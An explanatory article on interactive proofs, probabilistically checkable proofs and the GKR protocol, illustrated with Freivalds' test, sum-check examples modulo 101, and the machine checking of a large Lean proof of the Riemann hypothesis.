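# Interactive proofs, probabilistically checkable proofs and interactive oracle proofs: how a weak party can verify a computation it cannot redo

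## What does it mean to check a computation without redoing it?

Interactive proofs, probabilistically checkable proofs and interactive oracle proofs are three ways for someone with little computing power to check the claims of someone with far more. They come from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The powerful party, the *prover*, claims a result, such as that a certain program outputs 17 on a certain input, and may be lying. The weak party, the *verifier*, is honest, makes random choices, and accepts or rejects the claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, defined systems of this kind in 1985. Cryptographers have since built working software based on the theory, and some researchers now propose using it to check AI systems' claims.

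### Reading the whole proof

The ordinary way to check a mathematical claim is to read its proof from the first line to the last. If the proof is in a formal language, software can do the reading. A recent and rather extreme example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. This amounts to a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers fall. The proof was released without a paper, as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines in the language of the proof assistant Lean.

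Lean relies on a small program, its kernel, to check that each step of a proof follows by the rules of Lean's logic. Any kernel may have bugs, so users also export the proof to a plain data file and run independently written kernels on it. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, which prompted Breitner (2026) to look for a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. The result, described in *Riemann con leche*, was the kernel con-leche. Its correctness proof shows that if ordinary set theory is consistent, the con-leche algorithm accepts no false theorem.

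The export of Alpöge's proof was 61.6 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how several kernels checked it. Con-leche accepted the whole file in 3 minutes 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads and about 50 GB of memory. Nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. Another kernel, lean4lean, checked the compiled files instead and accepted them all. Lean's own kernel, which runs on a single thread, was still checking the export that evening. It had accepted the proof by the following afternoon, when the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. These times exclude compiling the source files, which took 21 hours on a large Amazon cloud machine according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

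No human has read the whole proof. Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, then called that number a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives 60,000. A 265-page working guide by Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Confidence in the theorem therefore rests on programs that checked every line and on people who read the *statement*. Reading the statement matters because a kernel can establish only that the code proves the formal statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. In the Riemann case, the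 statement is a few lines from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it.

Checking a proof by reading all of it takes more time and memory as the proof gets longer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads. That is 800 thread-seconds, against roughly 12,500 for the Riemann proof, which has about seven times as many lines. The comparison is only rough, because the machines probably differed and 64 threads rarely do eight times the work of eight. Buzzard's own machine did not have enough memory to compile a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 GB. Some Lean users now propose libraries of more than a billion lines, and de Moura writes that the present way of running external kernels does not scale that far.

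Sometimes someone finds a shorter proof. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which Jay says an ordinary machine with 12 cores can build in one to two hours. But the proof of a plain computation usually can't be shortened this way. If a program runs for a trillion steps, the obvious proof of its output is a log of every step. Checking that log line by line takes as much work as running the program again, so a verifier that is too weak to run the program can't check the log either.

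### Freivalds' test

A verifier can use randomness to check a computation without redoing it. The simplest example is a test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Suppose a prover has multiplied two matrices, A and B, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, and claims that the product is C. The schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each of the product's n² entries, so n³ in all. For n = 10,000, that is 10¹² multiplications. Faster methods exist, but none that people use in practice comes close to n².

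The verifier does the following instead:

1. Pick a list r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, and then A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Accept if A(Br) = Cr, and reject otherwise.

Each product of a matrix with a list takes at most n² = 10⁸ multiplications, so the three products in the test take at most 3 × 10⁸. (Two of them need only additions, since r contains only zeros and ones.) Computing the full matrix product takes more than 3,000 times as many multiplications.

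If C is correct, the test always passes, because A(Br) and (AB)r are equal. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The verifier rejects whenever Dr has a nonzero entry. Entry i of Dr is the sum of D_ij × r_j and other terms that do not involve r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of r_j can make the total zero, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. The verifier can repeat the test with fresh random bits, and each run at least halves the probability that a wrong C passes. Twenty runs take 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, less than a hundredth of the original work, and a wrong C passes all twenty with a probability below one in a million.

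Recomputing twenty randomly chosen entries of C would take even less work than Freivalds' test, but if the prover got exactly one of the 10⁸ entries wrong, these spot checks would miss it with probability 99.99998%. Each run of Freivalds' test catches the same error half the time, because r mixes every column of the matrix into the result. Much of the theory consists of finding ways to mix a computation like this, so that a small error in one place causes detectable disagreement almost everywhere.

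The prover must commit to C before learning r. If the prover knew that r began with two ones, it could add 1 to the first entry of some row of C and subtract 1 from the second, and the test would always pass.

### Completeness, soundness and the power of the prover

*Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim gets the verifier to accept. The *soundness error* is the largest probability with which any cheating prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim. One run of Freivalds' test has perfect completeness and a soundness error of 1/2. This probability is taken only over the verifier's coin flips, so the guarantee holds even if the prover's errors are rare or deliberately chosen.

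*Repetition* is the standard way to shrink the error. If one run has soundness error s, and the verifier does k independent runs in sequence and accepts only if every run accepts, the soundness error is at most sᵏ. Some definitions let the honest prover fail occasionally. For example, they may require only that the verifier accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. In that case, the verifier takes a majority vote over many runs, and both errors fall exponentially with the number of runs.

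In this field, a *proof* is more narrowly defined than in everyday speech, as one that is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. Freivalds' test qualifies because no amount of computing helps a cheating prover who does not know r. An *argument* is sound only against provers with bounded computing power. A typical argument uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. There are more files than fingerprints, so some files must share a fingerprint, and the system is secure only if nobody can find two that do. Most systems in practical use are arguments, because the weaker guarantee allows much shorter messages.

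### Polynomials over finite fields

Freivalds' test works for only one operation. To check arbitrary computations, researchers rewrite them as statements about polynomials and do the arithmetic in a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The simplest examples are the integers modulo a prime. Modulo 7, 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Numbers in a finite field stay bounded in size and need no rounding, and the verifier can pick one uniformly at random.

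The central fact is that two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree on at most d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. Each point where it is zero gives it a different linear factor, and it can have at most d of these.

This lets two people compare large files by sending very little data. Suppose each holds a file of a million numbers, and they want to know whether the files are identical. Each treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree below a million, over the integers modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. One person evaluates their polynomial at a random point and sends the point and the value, which is two numbers instead of a million. The other evaluates their own polynomial at the same point and compares the values. If the files differ anywhere, the values match with probability below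 10⁶ / (2.3 × 10¹⁸), or about 4 in 10 trillion.

A nonzero polynomial in several variables can vanish at very many points (xy is zero whenever x or y is), but the fraction of such points stays small. The *Schwartz-Zippel lemma* bounds this fraction. If a nonzero polynomial has total degree d, and each variable is picked independently at random from a finite set S of field elements, the polynomial is zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the size of S. The proof goes one variable at a time. Write the polynomial in powers of x₁, and let k be the highest power. The coefficient of x₁ᵏ is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables with degree at most d − k, so by the same lemma for fewer variables it vanishes with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it does not vanish, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone, which is zero with probability at most k/|S|.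 The two bounds add up to d/|S|. Freivalds' bound is a special case, since each entry of Dr is a polynomial of degree 1 in the entries of r, and S = {0, 1} gives 1/2. Drawing the entries of r from a large field instead would reduce the error probability to almost zero in a single run.

Data usually comes as a table, and the *low-degree extension* turns a table into a polynomial: it is the low-degree polynomial over a finite field that agrees with the table's values. Take the table 2, 5, 3 at the points 0, 1, 2, modulo 7. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 fits, namely x² + 2x + 2, and its values at all seven points of the field are

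2, 5, 3, 3, 5, 2, 1.

Now change the last entry of the table from 3 to 4. The polynomial becomes 5x² + 5x + 2, with values

2, 5, 4, 6, 4, 5, 2.

Changing one of the three entries has changed five of the seven. Tables can also have extensions in many variables, which keeps the degree very low. If a table has 2ᵐ entries, indexed by m bits, exactly one polynomial in m variables agrees with it and has degree at most 1 in each variable. A table of about a million entries (m = 20) has an extension of total degree at most 20. The sum-check protocol, the main tool of interactive proofs, depends on this low degree.

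The one-variable version is called the *Reed-Solomon code*. Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon introduced it in 1960, and compact discs use it to correct errors caused by scratches. The message is a list of k values, and the codeword is the list of values that the fitting polynomial of degree below k takes at N points. Two such polynomials agree on at most k − 1 points, so two different codewords differ in at least N − k + 1 places. With k = 3 and N = 7 that is five, as above. If a codeword is the wrong one, a reader who samples a few places will probably notice. A cheating prover can also send a string that is not a codeword, and ruling that out requires a separate test.

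### How hard a claim, and how much to read

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources they need, with "polynomial" meaning at most some fixed power of the input's length.

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a written proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time.
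- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **NEXP** is the counterpart of NP in which the written proof may be exponentially long and the checking may take exponential time.

Each class contains the ones above it. Deciding whether a statement has a Lean proof of at most a given number of lines, say 17 million, is essentially an NP problem (with the length counted as part of the input's size), and a kernel is the machine that checks the proof. NP describes what a verifier can do if it reads the whole proof and makes no random choices. The three models in the table below let the verifier make random choices, and they differ in how the prover delivers its evidence and how much of it the verifier reads. Two of them use a *proof string*, a long message that the prover must fix before the verifier chooses which symbols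 to read; reading one symbol is a *proof query*. The "oracle" in "interactive oracle proof" is such a string. The PCP theorem is the result that a handful of proof queries can suffice for every problem in NP.

| Model | What the prover sends | What the verifier reads |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof (IP) | A series of messages, in reply to the verifier's questions | Every message in full |
| Probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) | One long proof string, with no conversation | A few randomly chosen symbols |
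| Interactive oracle proof (IOP) | Several long proof strings, with random challenges from the verifier in between | A few symbols of each string |

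## How can questioning a single untrusted prover establish a claim?

The writer of a proof has to anticipate every question a reader might ask, whereas students in a classroom can interrupt at the difficult steps. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) used this comparison to introduce the *interactive proof* in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. Their prover has unlimited computing power, and their verifier runs in polynomial time. The class IP contains the problems whose "yes" answers can be proved to such a verifier through interaction.

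The verifier's coin flips are essential. Without them, the prover could work out every question beforehand and write down the whole conversation as an ordinary proof, so IP would equal NP. The conversation seems to be essential too. Many researchers suspect that a verifier who reads a single written message and then flips coins can check nothing beyond NP.

Babai's version, presented at the same conference, has a verifier called Arthur and a prover called Merlin, who sees each of Arthur's coin flips as soon as it happens. Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier keep its coins secret and believed this made their model strictly stronger. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser soon showed that secrecy adds almost no power, because any proof with secret coins can be converted into one with public coins by adding at most two messages.

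### Telling two graphs apart

The 1985 paper's first example was a protocol for proving that a number is not a square modulo m. That claim already had a short written proof, the prime factors of m, so the example did not show that a conversation lets the verifier check anything new. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave a better candidate a year later in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*.

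A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Proving that two graphs are isomorphic is easy, since the prover just sends the relabelling. Proving that they are not is harder. Two graphs with 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible relabellings to rule out, and nobody then knew a kind of short written proof that worked for every pair. The interactive proof is very simple:

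1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random, and sends the result.
2. The prover names the graph that the verifier chose.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so it contains no information about the coin and any prover is wrong half the time. The verifier can reduce the soundness error to 2⁻ᵐ by sending m shuffled copies at once, each with its own coin flip.

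This was a single, rather special problem, and most theorists still believed that IP was not much larger than NP, according to *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992). In particular, they doubted that a prover could show that a Boolean formula has no solution. Such a formula combines true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT, and an assignment of values *satisfies* it if it makes the whole formula true. One satisfying assignment is enough to prove that a formula has a solution. To prove that it has none, the obvious evidence is a table of all 2ⁿ assignments to its n variables, which is too long for a polynomial-time verifier to read.

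### The sum-check protocol

The tool that overturned this belief, the *sum-check protocol*, came out of work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan in December 1989. In its usual modern form, it starts from a polynomial g in n variables over a finite field F. The prover claims that the values of g at every combination of zeros and ones add up to c. Checking this directly takes 2ⁿ evaluations. The protocol assumes only that the verifier can evaluate g at one point of its choice.

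1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. It should be the sum of g(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all 0/1 values of x₂, …, xₙ.
2. The verifier checks that the degree of g₁ is no higher than the degree of g in x₁, and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random element r₁ of F and sends it to the prover. The prover must now defend a smaller claim, that the sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) over the remaining variables is g₁(r₁).
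4. The two parties treat x₂ in the same way, then x₃, and so on, until every variable has a random value.
5. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts if the result equals gₙ(rₙ), the value that the last message implies.

If g has degree d in each variable, each of the prover's messages contains d + 1 field elements. For 40 variables and degree 3, the sum has about 1.1 trillion terms, but the prover sends only 160 numbers. The verifier does a few hundred arithmetic operations and evaluates g once. The honest prover does far more work than the verifier, though the number of terms in its sums halves each round.

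Here is a small example over the integers modulo 101. Let

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + 2x₁x₃,

and let the prover claim, correctly, that the sum over the eight 0/1 inputs is 8. Leaving x₁ as a variable X and adding up the four cases for x₂ and x₃ gives 6X + 1, which is the prover's first message. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 7, add up to 8. It then picks 5 as its random challenge. Since 6 × 5 + 1 = 31, the new claim is that g(5, x₂, x₃) sums to 31.

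In the second round, the prover sends 11X + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 21, which add up to 31, as they should. The verifier picks 9, and 11 × 9 + 10 = 109, which is 8 modulo 101. In the third round, the prover sends 19X + 45. Its values at 0 and 1 are 45 and 64, which add up to 109, matching the 8 modulo 101 from the previous round. The verifier picks 20, and 19 × 20 + 45 = 425, which is 21 modulo 101. Finally, the verifier itself computes g(5, 9, 20) = 45 + 180 + 200 = 425. This is also 21 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

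### Why a false sum almost never survives

Suppose that the prover claims a sum of 9 instead. It can't send the true polynomial 6X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 8 and the verifier would reject. It sends 7X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 8. That passes the check, but the two polynomials agree only at X = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, which has probability 1/101, the prover starts the second round with another false claim. The table shows one such prover facing the same three challenges. The last two columns give the value of each message at the challenge, modulo 101.

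| Round | True message | Cheating message | Challenge | True value | Cheating value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6X + 1 | 7X + 1 | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| 2 | 11X + 10 | 16X + 10 | 9 | 8 | 53 |
| 3 | 19X + 45 | 64X + 45 | 20 | 21 | 12 |

Every cheating message is consistent with the one before it. In the second round, for example, the values 10 and 26 add up to 36. But the prover is eventually committed to the claim that g(5, 9, 20) = 12, and the verifier computes the value as 21 and rejects.

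A different choice of lines would not help the prover much. In each round, its false line can agree with the true one at no more than one of the 101 possible challenges, so it escapes with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%. The same reasoning works in general. If the current claim is false, any message that passes the check differs from the true polynomial, so the two agree on at most d points. A false claim therefore becomes true in any given round with probability at most d/|F|. Over n rounds, the soundness error is at most

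nd/|F|,

the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field. For the sum with 40 variables and degree 3, over the field of 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Textbooks often let d be the total degree of g, which would give a bound of 6/101 in the small example. The largest degree in any single variable is enough, and gives the tighter bound of 3/101. In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) used the proof assistant Isabelle to give machine-checked proofs that the total-degree bound holds and that an honest prover always succeeds. They did this because published proof systems have repeatedly contained mistakes, one of which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash.

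The protocol doesn't work without two details that are easy to overlook, the degree check and the order of the messages. Without the degree check, the prover could send 6X + 2 − X¹⁰⁰. Modulo 101, X¹⁰⁰ is 0 at X = 0 and 1 everywhere else, so this polynomial agrees with 6X + 1 except at 0, where it is 2 instead of 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, as the false claim requires, and unless the verifier picks 0, the remaining claims are all true. The order matters because a prover that knew the first challenge would be 5 could send 62X + 24. Its values at 0 and 1 also add up to 9 (24 + 86 = 110), but at X = 5 it has the correct value of 31, so the prover could be honest from then on. The verifier therefore reveals each challenge only after receiving the prover's polynomial. The challenge doesn't have to be secret after that, so sum-check is a public-coin protocol in Babai's sense.

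In some applications, the verifier cannot perform the last step, evaluating g, by itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, uses sum-check to prove facts about the training of a language model, and the verifier cannot evaluate the polynomials involved without help because they are built from tables. Sum-check then only reduces the original claim to a smaller one about the value of a table's polynomial at one point, which must be proved by other means. Thaler (2025) still argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the fastest provers for short, non-interactive arguments get their speed from sum-check.

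### From formulas to polynomials

*Arithmetization* turns a Boolean formula into a polynomial that has the same value at every 0/1 input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The rules are short:

- NOT a becomes 1 − a.
- a AND b becomes ab.
- a OR b becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), because "a or b" means that a and b are not both false.

Take the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₃). Its polynomial is

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃).

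Each satisfying assignment adds 1 to the sum over all 0/1 inputs and every other assignment adds 0, so the sum is the number of satisfying assignments. The prover can use sum-check to prove this count. Here the honest prover's first message is 2 + X − X². It equals 2 at both X = 0 and X = 1, because two satisfying assignments have x₁ false and two have x₁ true, for a total of 4. At X = 5 it equals −18, or 83 modulo 101. This value has no logical meaning, since no variable can be "5 true", but the verifier uses values like it to detect a false count.

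In this case the verifier can carry out the last step alone, because it has the formula and can put in the random values and work through the NOTs, ANDs and ORs one at a time. The degree of the polynomial is at most the length of the formula, which keeps the messages short. The field must be large enough, however, because modulo 101 a formula with exactly 101 satisfying assignments would seem to have none. A prime above 2ⁿ prevents this and needs only about n + 1 binary digits, so the arithmetic stays fast.

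A prover can now show that a formula has no satisfying assignment by proving that the sum is 0. Theorists had expected interactive proofs to fail on this kind of claim. The protocol relies on access to the whole formula, so it does not work for a computation that consults a black box, such as a human judge.

The first protocol of this kind, by Lund and colleagues, verified the *permanent* of an N × N matrix rather than a count of satisfying assignments. The permanent is a sum of N! products, each with one entry from every row and every column. Leslie Valiant had shown that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. The prover states the permanent and then the permanents of N smaller matrices, which together determine it. If the original claim is false, at least one of the new claims is too, but the verifier doesn't know which.

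The two parties therefore merge the claims in pairs. For matrices C and D, the permanent of C + x(D − C) is a polynomial in x that equals C's permanent at x = 0 and D's at x = 1. The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier checks it against the two claimed values. The verifier then picks a random x, which replaces the two claims with one claim about one matrix. If either old claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. Repeating the whole process leads to a 1 × 1 matrix, whose permanent the verifier can read off.

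### Alternating quantifiers and IP = PSPACE

Babai's 1990 article *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes how Nisan announced on 27 November 1989 that the permanent had an interactive proof with several provers, whom the verifier questions separately. A version with one prover went out by e-mail on 13 December. Babai thought that at least a dozen people then started racing to extend it to all of PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. On 26 December, Adi Shamir sent a message from Israel with the subject line "IP=PSPACE".

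Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that interactive proofs can establish exactly the claims in PSPACE. The hard part was showing that every claim in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Interactive proofs can't establish claims outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time, reusing the same memory, and compute the best chance that any prover has of convincing the verifier.

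Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed in the 1970s that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as the question of whether a *quantified* Boolean formula is true. In such a formula, each variable comes with "for all" or "there exists". Questions about games have this form: is there a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a move for White, and so on, that ends in a win? To arithmetize the formula, we replace "there exists x" by the sum of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "for all x" by the product of those two values. The final number is zero if the formula is false and positive if it is true.

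For example, the polynomial xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) is 1 if the bits x and y are equal and 0 if they differ. "For all x there exists y such that x = y" is true. Adding over y gives (1 − x) + x = 1, and multiplying over x gives 1 × 1 = 1. Swapping the quantifiers gives "there exists y such that for all x, x = y", which is false. Multiplying over x gives (1 − y) × y = y − y². This is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1, so adding over y gives 0.

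The protocol proceeds as before, except that for a "for all" the verifier checks the product of the two values instead of their sum. But these products can raise the polynomial's degree. In the example, the polynomial had degree 1 in y, and multiplying over x raised this to 2. Every "for all" can double the degree of the variables that come before it, so after 40 of them the degree may exceed a trillion. An honest prover would then have to send a message with a trillion coefficients, which the verifier could not read. The error bound nd/|F| would also be useless unless the field grew along with the degree.

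Shamir kept the degree down by rewriting the formula. He renamed the variables after each "for all", so that no variable passes through more than two of them. The rewritten formula's length is at most about the square of the original's, and the degrees stay proportional to the original length. Alexander Shen then found a simpler method. Since x² = x when x is 0 or 1, replacing every higher power of a variable with the variable itself doesn't change the polynomial's values when all its variables are 0 or 1. In the example, y − y² becomes y − y, which is 0.

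The verifier can't trust the prover to make this replacement correctly, so it checks each one in an extra round. Suppose the verifier holds a claimed value v for the reduced polynomial at a random point r. The prover sends the unreduced polynomial s(X), and the verifier checks that the line through its values at 0 and 1 has the value v at r, that is, (1 − r)s(0) + r·s(1) = v. The verifier then picks a new random point for the same variable, and the claim to check becomes the value of s at that point. With n variables there are on the order of n² rounds, which is still polynomial, and all the messages are short.

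Another difficulty is that the final number can have exponentially many digits. The prover therefore starts by naming a prime of moderate size that does not divide it, and both parties calculate modulo that prime. If the formula is false, the number is 0, which every prime divides, so the choice of prime can't help a cheating prover.

### The cost of being honest

Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, so the theorem lets a polynomial-time verifier check claims that are thought to have no short written proof. But it puts no useful limit on the honest prover's work. A protocol can satisfy the 1985 definition even if nobody could run the honest prover in practice. With 100 variables, a prover that adds up the terms directly has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them, which would take 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ terms a second.

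The prover may have to solve a harder problem than the one in dispute. To show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the prover in Lund and colleagues' protocol must answer questions about *how many* assignments satisfy various formulas. Counting them is generally thought to be much harder than finding out whether any exist. In 1992 they left open whether another protocol could work with a prover that can only decide satisfiability.

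This method is even less practical for checking an ordinary program. Translating the program into a quantified formula introduces variables for the bits of its memory, and the honest prover sums over all the values those bits could have, including combinations that never occurred in the run. Proving the result of a program that finished in a minute can therefore take exponential time. The verifier may also gain little, since "polynomial time" may be long enough to run the program again.

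A protocol is *doubly efficient* if its honest prover does little more work than the computation itself and its verifier does far less. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) is part of an effort to bring Shamir's theorem closer to this standard. Its construction checks many claims in a batch, and its base case uses an older sum-check protocol for computations expressed as layered circuits.

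## Can both the prover and the verifier be efficient?

Shamir's prover needs exponential time because it sums over every value that the computation's memory could hold. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) avoids this with a protocol, GKR, that checks one parallel step of the computation at a time and was first presented in 2008. The honest prover runs in polynomial time and, for a large class of computations, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. GKR is still a proof and not just an argument, because it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

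### Layered circuits

An *arithmetic circuit* is a network of gates, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers from a finite field. In a *layered* circuit, layer 0 holds the output, layer L holds the n inputs, and every gate in layer i takes its two numbers from layer i + 1. The circuit's depth is L, and its size S is the total number of gates. Depth corresponds to the time the computation would take on a machine with unlimited parallel processors, and size corresponds to the total work.

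Give each gate in a layer a label of k bits, and let Vᵢ be the low-degree extension of the table of gate values in layer i, with degree at most 1 in each variable. The wiring has extensions too. The polynomial addᵢ(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z in layer i adds gates b and c in layer i + 1, and 0 for all other labels. The polynomial multᵢ does the same for multiplication. In the form that later implementations use, the equation that links two neighbouring layers is

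Vᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) · Vᵢ₊₁(c) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels b and c. If z is the label of a gate, every term vanishes except the one for the two gates that feed it. Both sides have degree at most 1 in each variable of z, and they agree at every label, so they agree everywhere in the field. The value of Vᵢ at any point is therefore a sum over 0/1 inputs, which is what the sum-check protocol can verify.

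### From one layer to the next

The verifier starts with a claim about the output and works down towards the inputs. Suppose it has reached the claim that Vᵢ(z) = r.

1. The two parties run sum-check on the equation above, which has 2k variables. The verifier ends up needing the value of the bracketed expression at random points b and c.
2. It can evaluate the two wiring polynomials there, but not Vᵢ₊₁(b) and Vᵢ₊₁(c), which depend on gates it never computed. The prover sends these two values, and the verifier checks that they fit the result of the sum-check.
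3. The verifier now has two claims about layer i + 1. Both parties take the straight line through b and c, and the prover sends the polynomial q(t) that gives Vᵢ₊₁ along this line. Its degree is at most k.
4. The verifier checks that q(0) and q(1) match the two claimed values, picks a random t, and keeps only the claim that Vᵢ₊₁ equals q(t) at the corresponding point of the line.

After L layers, the remaining claim is about the low-degree extension of the input, which the verifier computes itself. Without the merging in steps 3 and 4, the number of claims would double with each layer and exceed a trillion after 40.

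For example, the circuit for (x₁ + x₂) × (x₃ × x₄) with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, modulo 101, outputs 36. The two gates in layer 1 have the values 3 and 12, so V₁(x) = 3 + 9x. The output gate multiplies gate 0 by gate 1, so its wiring polynomial is (1 − b)c. The prover has to show that (1 − b)c · V₁(b) · V₁(c) adds up to 36 over the four 0/1 pairs. Its first message is 36 + 72X + 94X², whose values at 0 and 1 are 36 and 0. The verifier picks 4, where the value is 10. The second message is 53X + 58X², with values 0 and 10, and the verifier picks 5, where the value is 99.

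The verifier computes (1 − 4) × 5 = −15, and the prover sends V₁(4) = 39 and V₁(5) = 48. The product −15 × 39 × 48 is 99 modulo 101, as required. But the false values 1 and 54 would also pass this test, so the verifier has to check both claimed values. The prover's polynomial along the line 4 + t is 39 + 9t. The verifier picks t = 10, which leaves the single claim that V₁(14) = 129, or 28 modulo 101. The next round of sum-check and merging turns this into a claim about V₂(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, the extension of the four inputs.

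A false claim can become true in the sum-check of one layer with probability at most 4k/|F|, and in the merging with probability at most k/|F|. Over the whole circuit, the soundness error is at most 5kL/|F|. For 1,000 layers of about a million gates each (k = 20) and a field of 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, this bound is about 4 in 100 trillion. To prove the result of these billion operations, the prover sends 141 numbers per layer, or about 1.1 megabytes in total.

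### Which computations it covers

In general, the prover's time is polynomial in S, and the number of bits the prover and verifier exchange is about L times a power of log S. The verifier's time is n times a polynomial in L and log S, and its memory is proportional to log S. These figures assume that the verifier can evaluate the wiring polynomials quickly. For an arbitrary circuit it can't, because just reading the wiring takes as long as running the computation.

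Goldwasser and colleagues solve this for circuits that a program with very little memory can generate. The prover supplies the values of the wiring polynomials and proves them correct with a second run of the protocol, on a circuit whose wiring is regular enough for the verifier to evaluate by itself. For other circuits, the verifier can do the slow work of evaluating the wiring polynomials before it knows the input, because the evaluation points depend only on its own coin flips. But it can use the stored values only once, because the prover would already know the challenges in a second run.

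The protocol works best on shallow circuits, such as those for multiplying matrices. A program that hashes a number a billion times in a row is a bad case, since each step needs the previous result. L is then at least a billion, so using the protocol saves the verifier no work over running the program itself.

If such a program uses very little memory, we can flatten it by listing every possible state of the memory and making a table of which state leads to which in one step. Combining this table with itself gives the table for two steps, and repeating this gives the tables for four, eight and so on, so about 30 rounds cover a billion steps. But the table grows quickly with memory, since 20 bits give about a million states and a trillion entries, and every further bit multiplies the number of entries by four.

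Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, raised this memory limit from roughly log n bits to a small fixed power of n. Their protocol handles any polynomial-time computation within that limit, even a highly sequential one, with a polynomial-time prover and an almost linear-time verifier. It uses a constant number of rounds, whereas the number in GKR grows with the circuit's depth.

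The protocol cuts a long run into segments, and the prover sends the contents of the memory at each cut, which is practical only if the memory is small. If the final result is wrong, at least one segment must be wrong, but there may be only one, so checking a random segment would probably miss it. Checking each segment separately would take too much work. Reingold and colleagues showed how to check all the segments together with much less work, provided that the proof for each segment is *unambiguous*, meaning that a prover who departs from the prescribed messages will almost certainly fail, even if the claim is true. Applying this repeatedly gives proofs for longer and longer runs.

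An interactive proof with an efficient verifier can only check computations that use a limited amount of memory. The reasoning that shows nothing outside PSPACE has an interactive proof also shows that if a verifier can check a claim in time t, a machine can decide the claim with memory polynomial in t. An almost linear-time verifier therefore can't check computations whose memory needs grow faster than some fixed power of n, although this limit doesn't apply to arguments.

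### Faster provers

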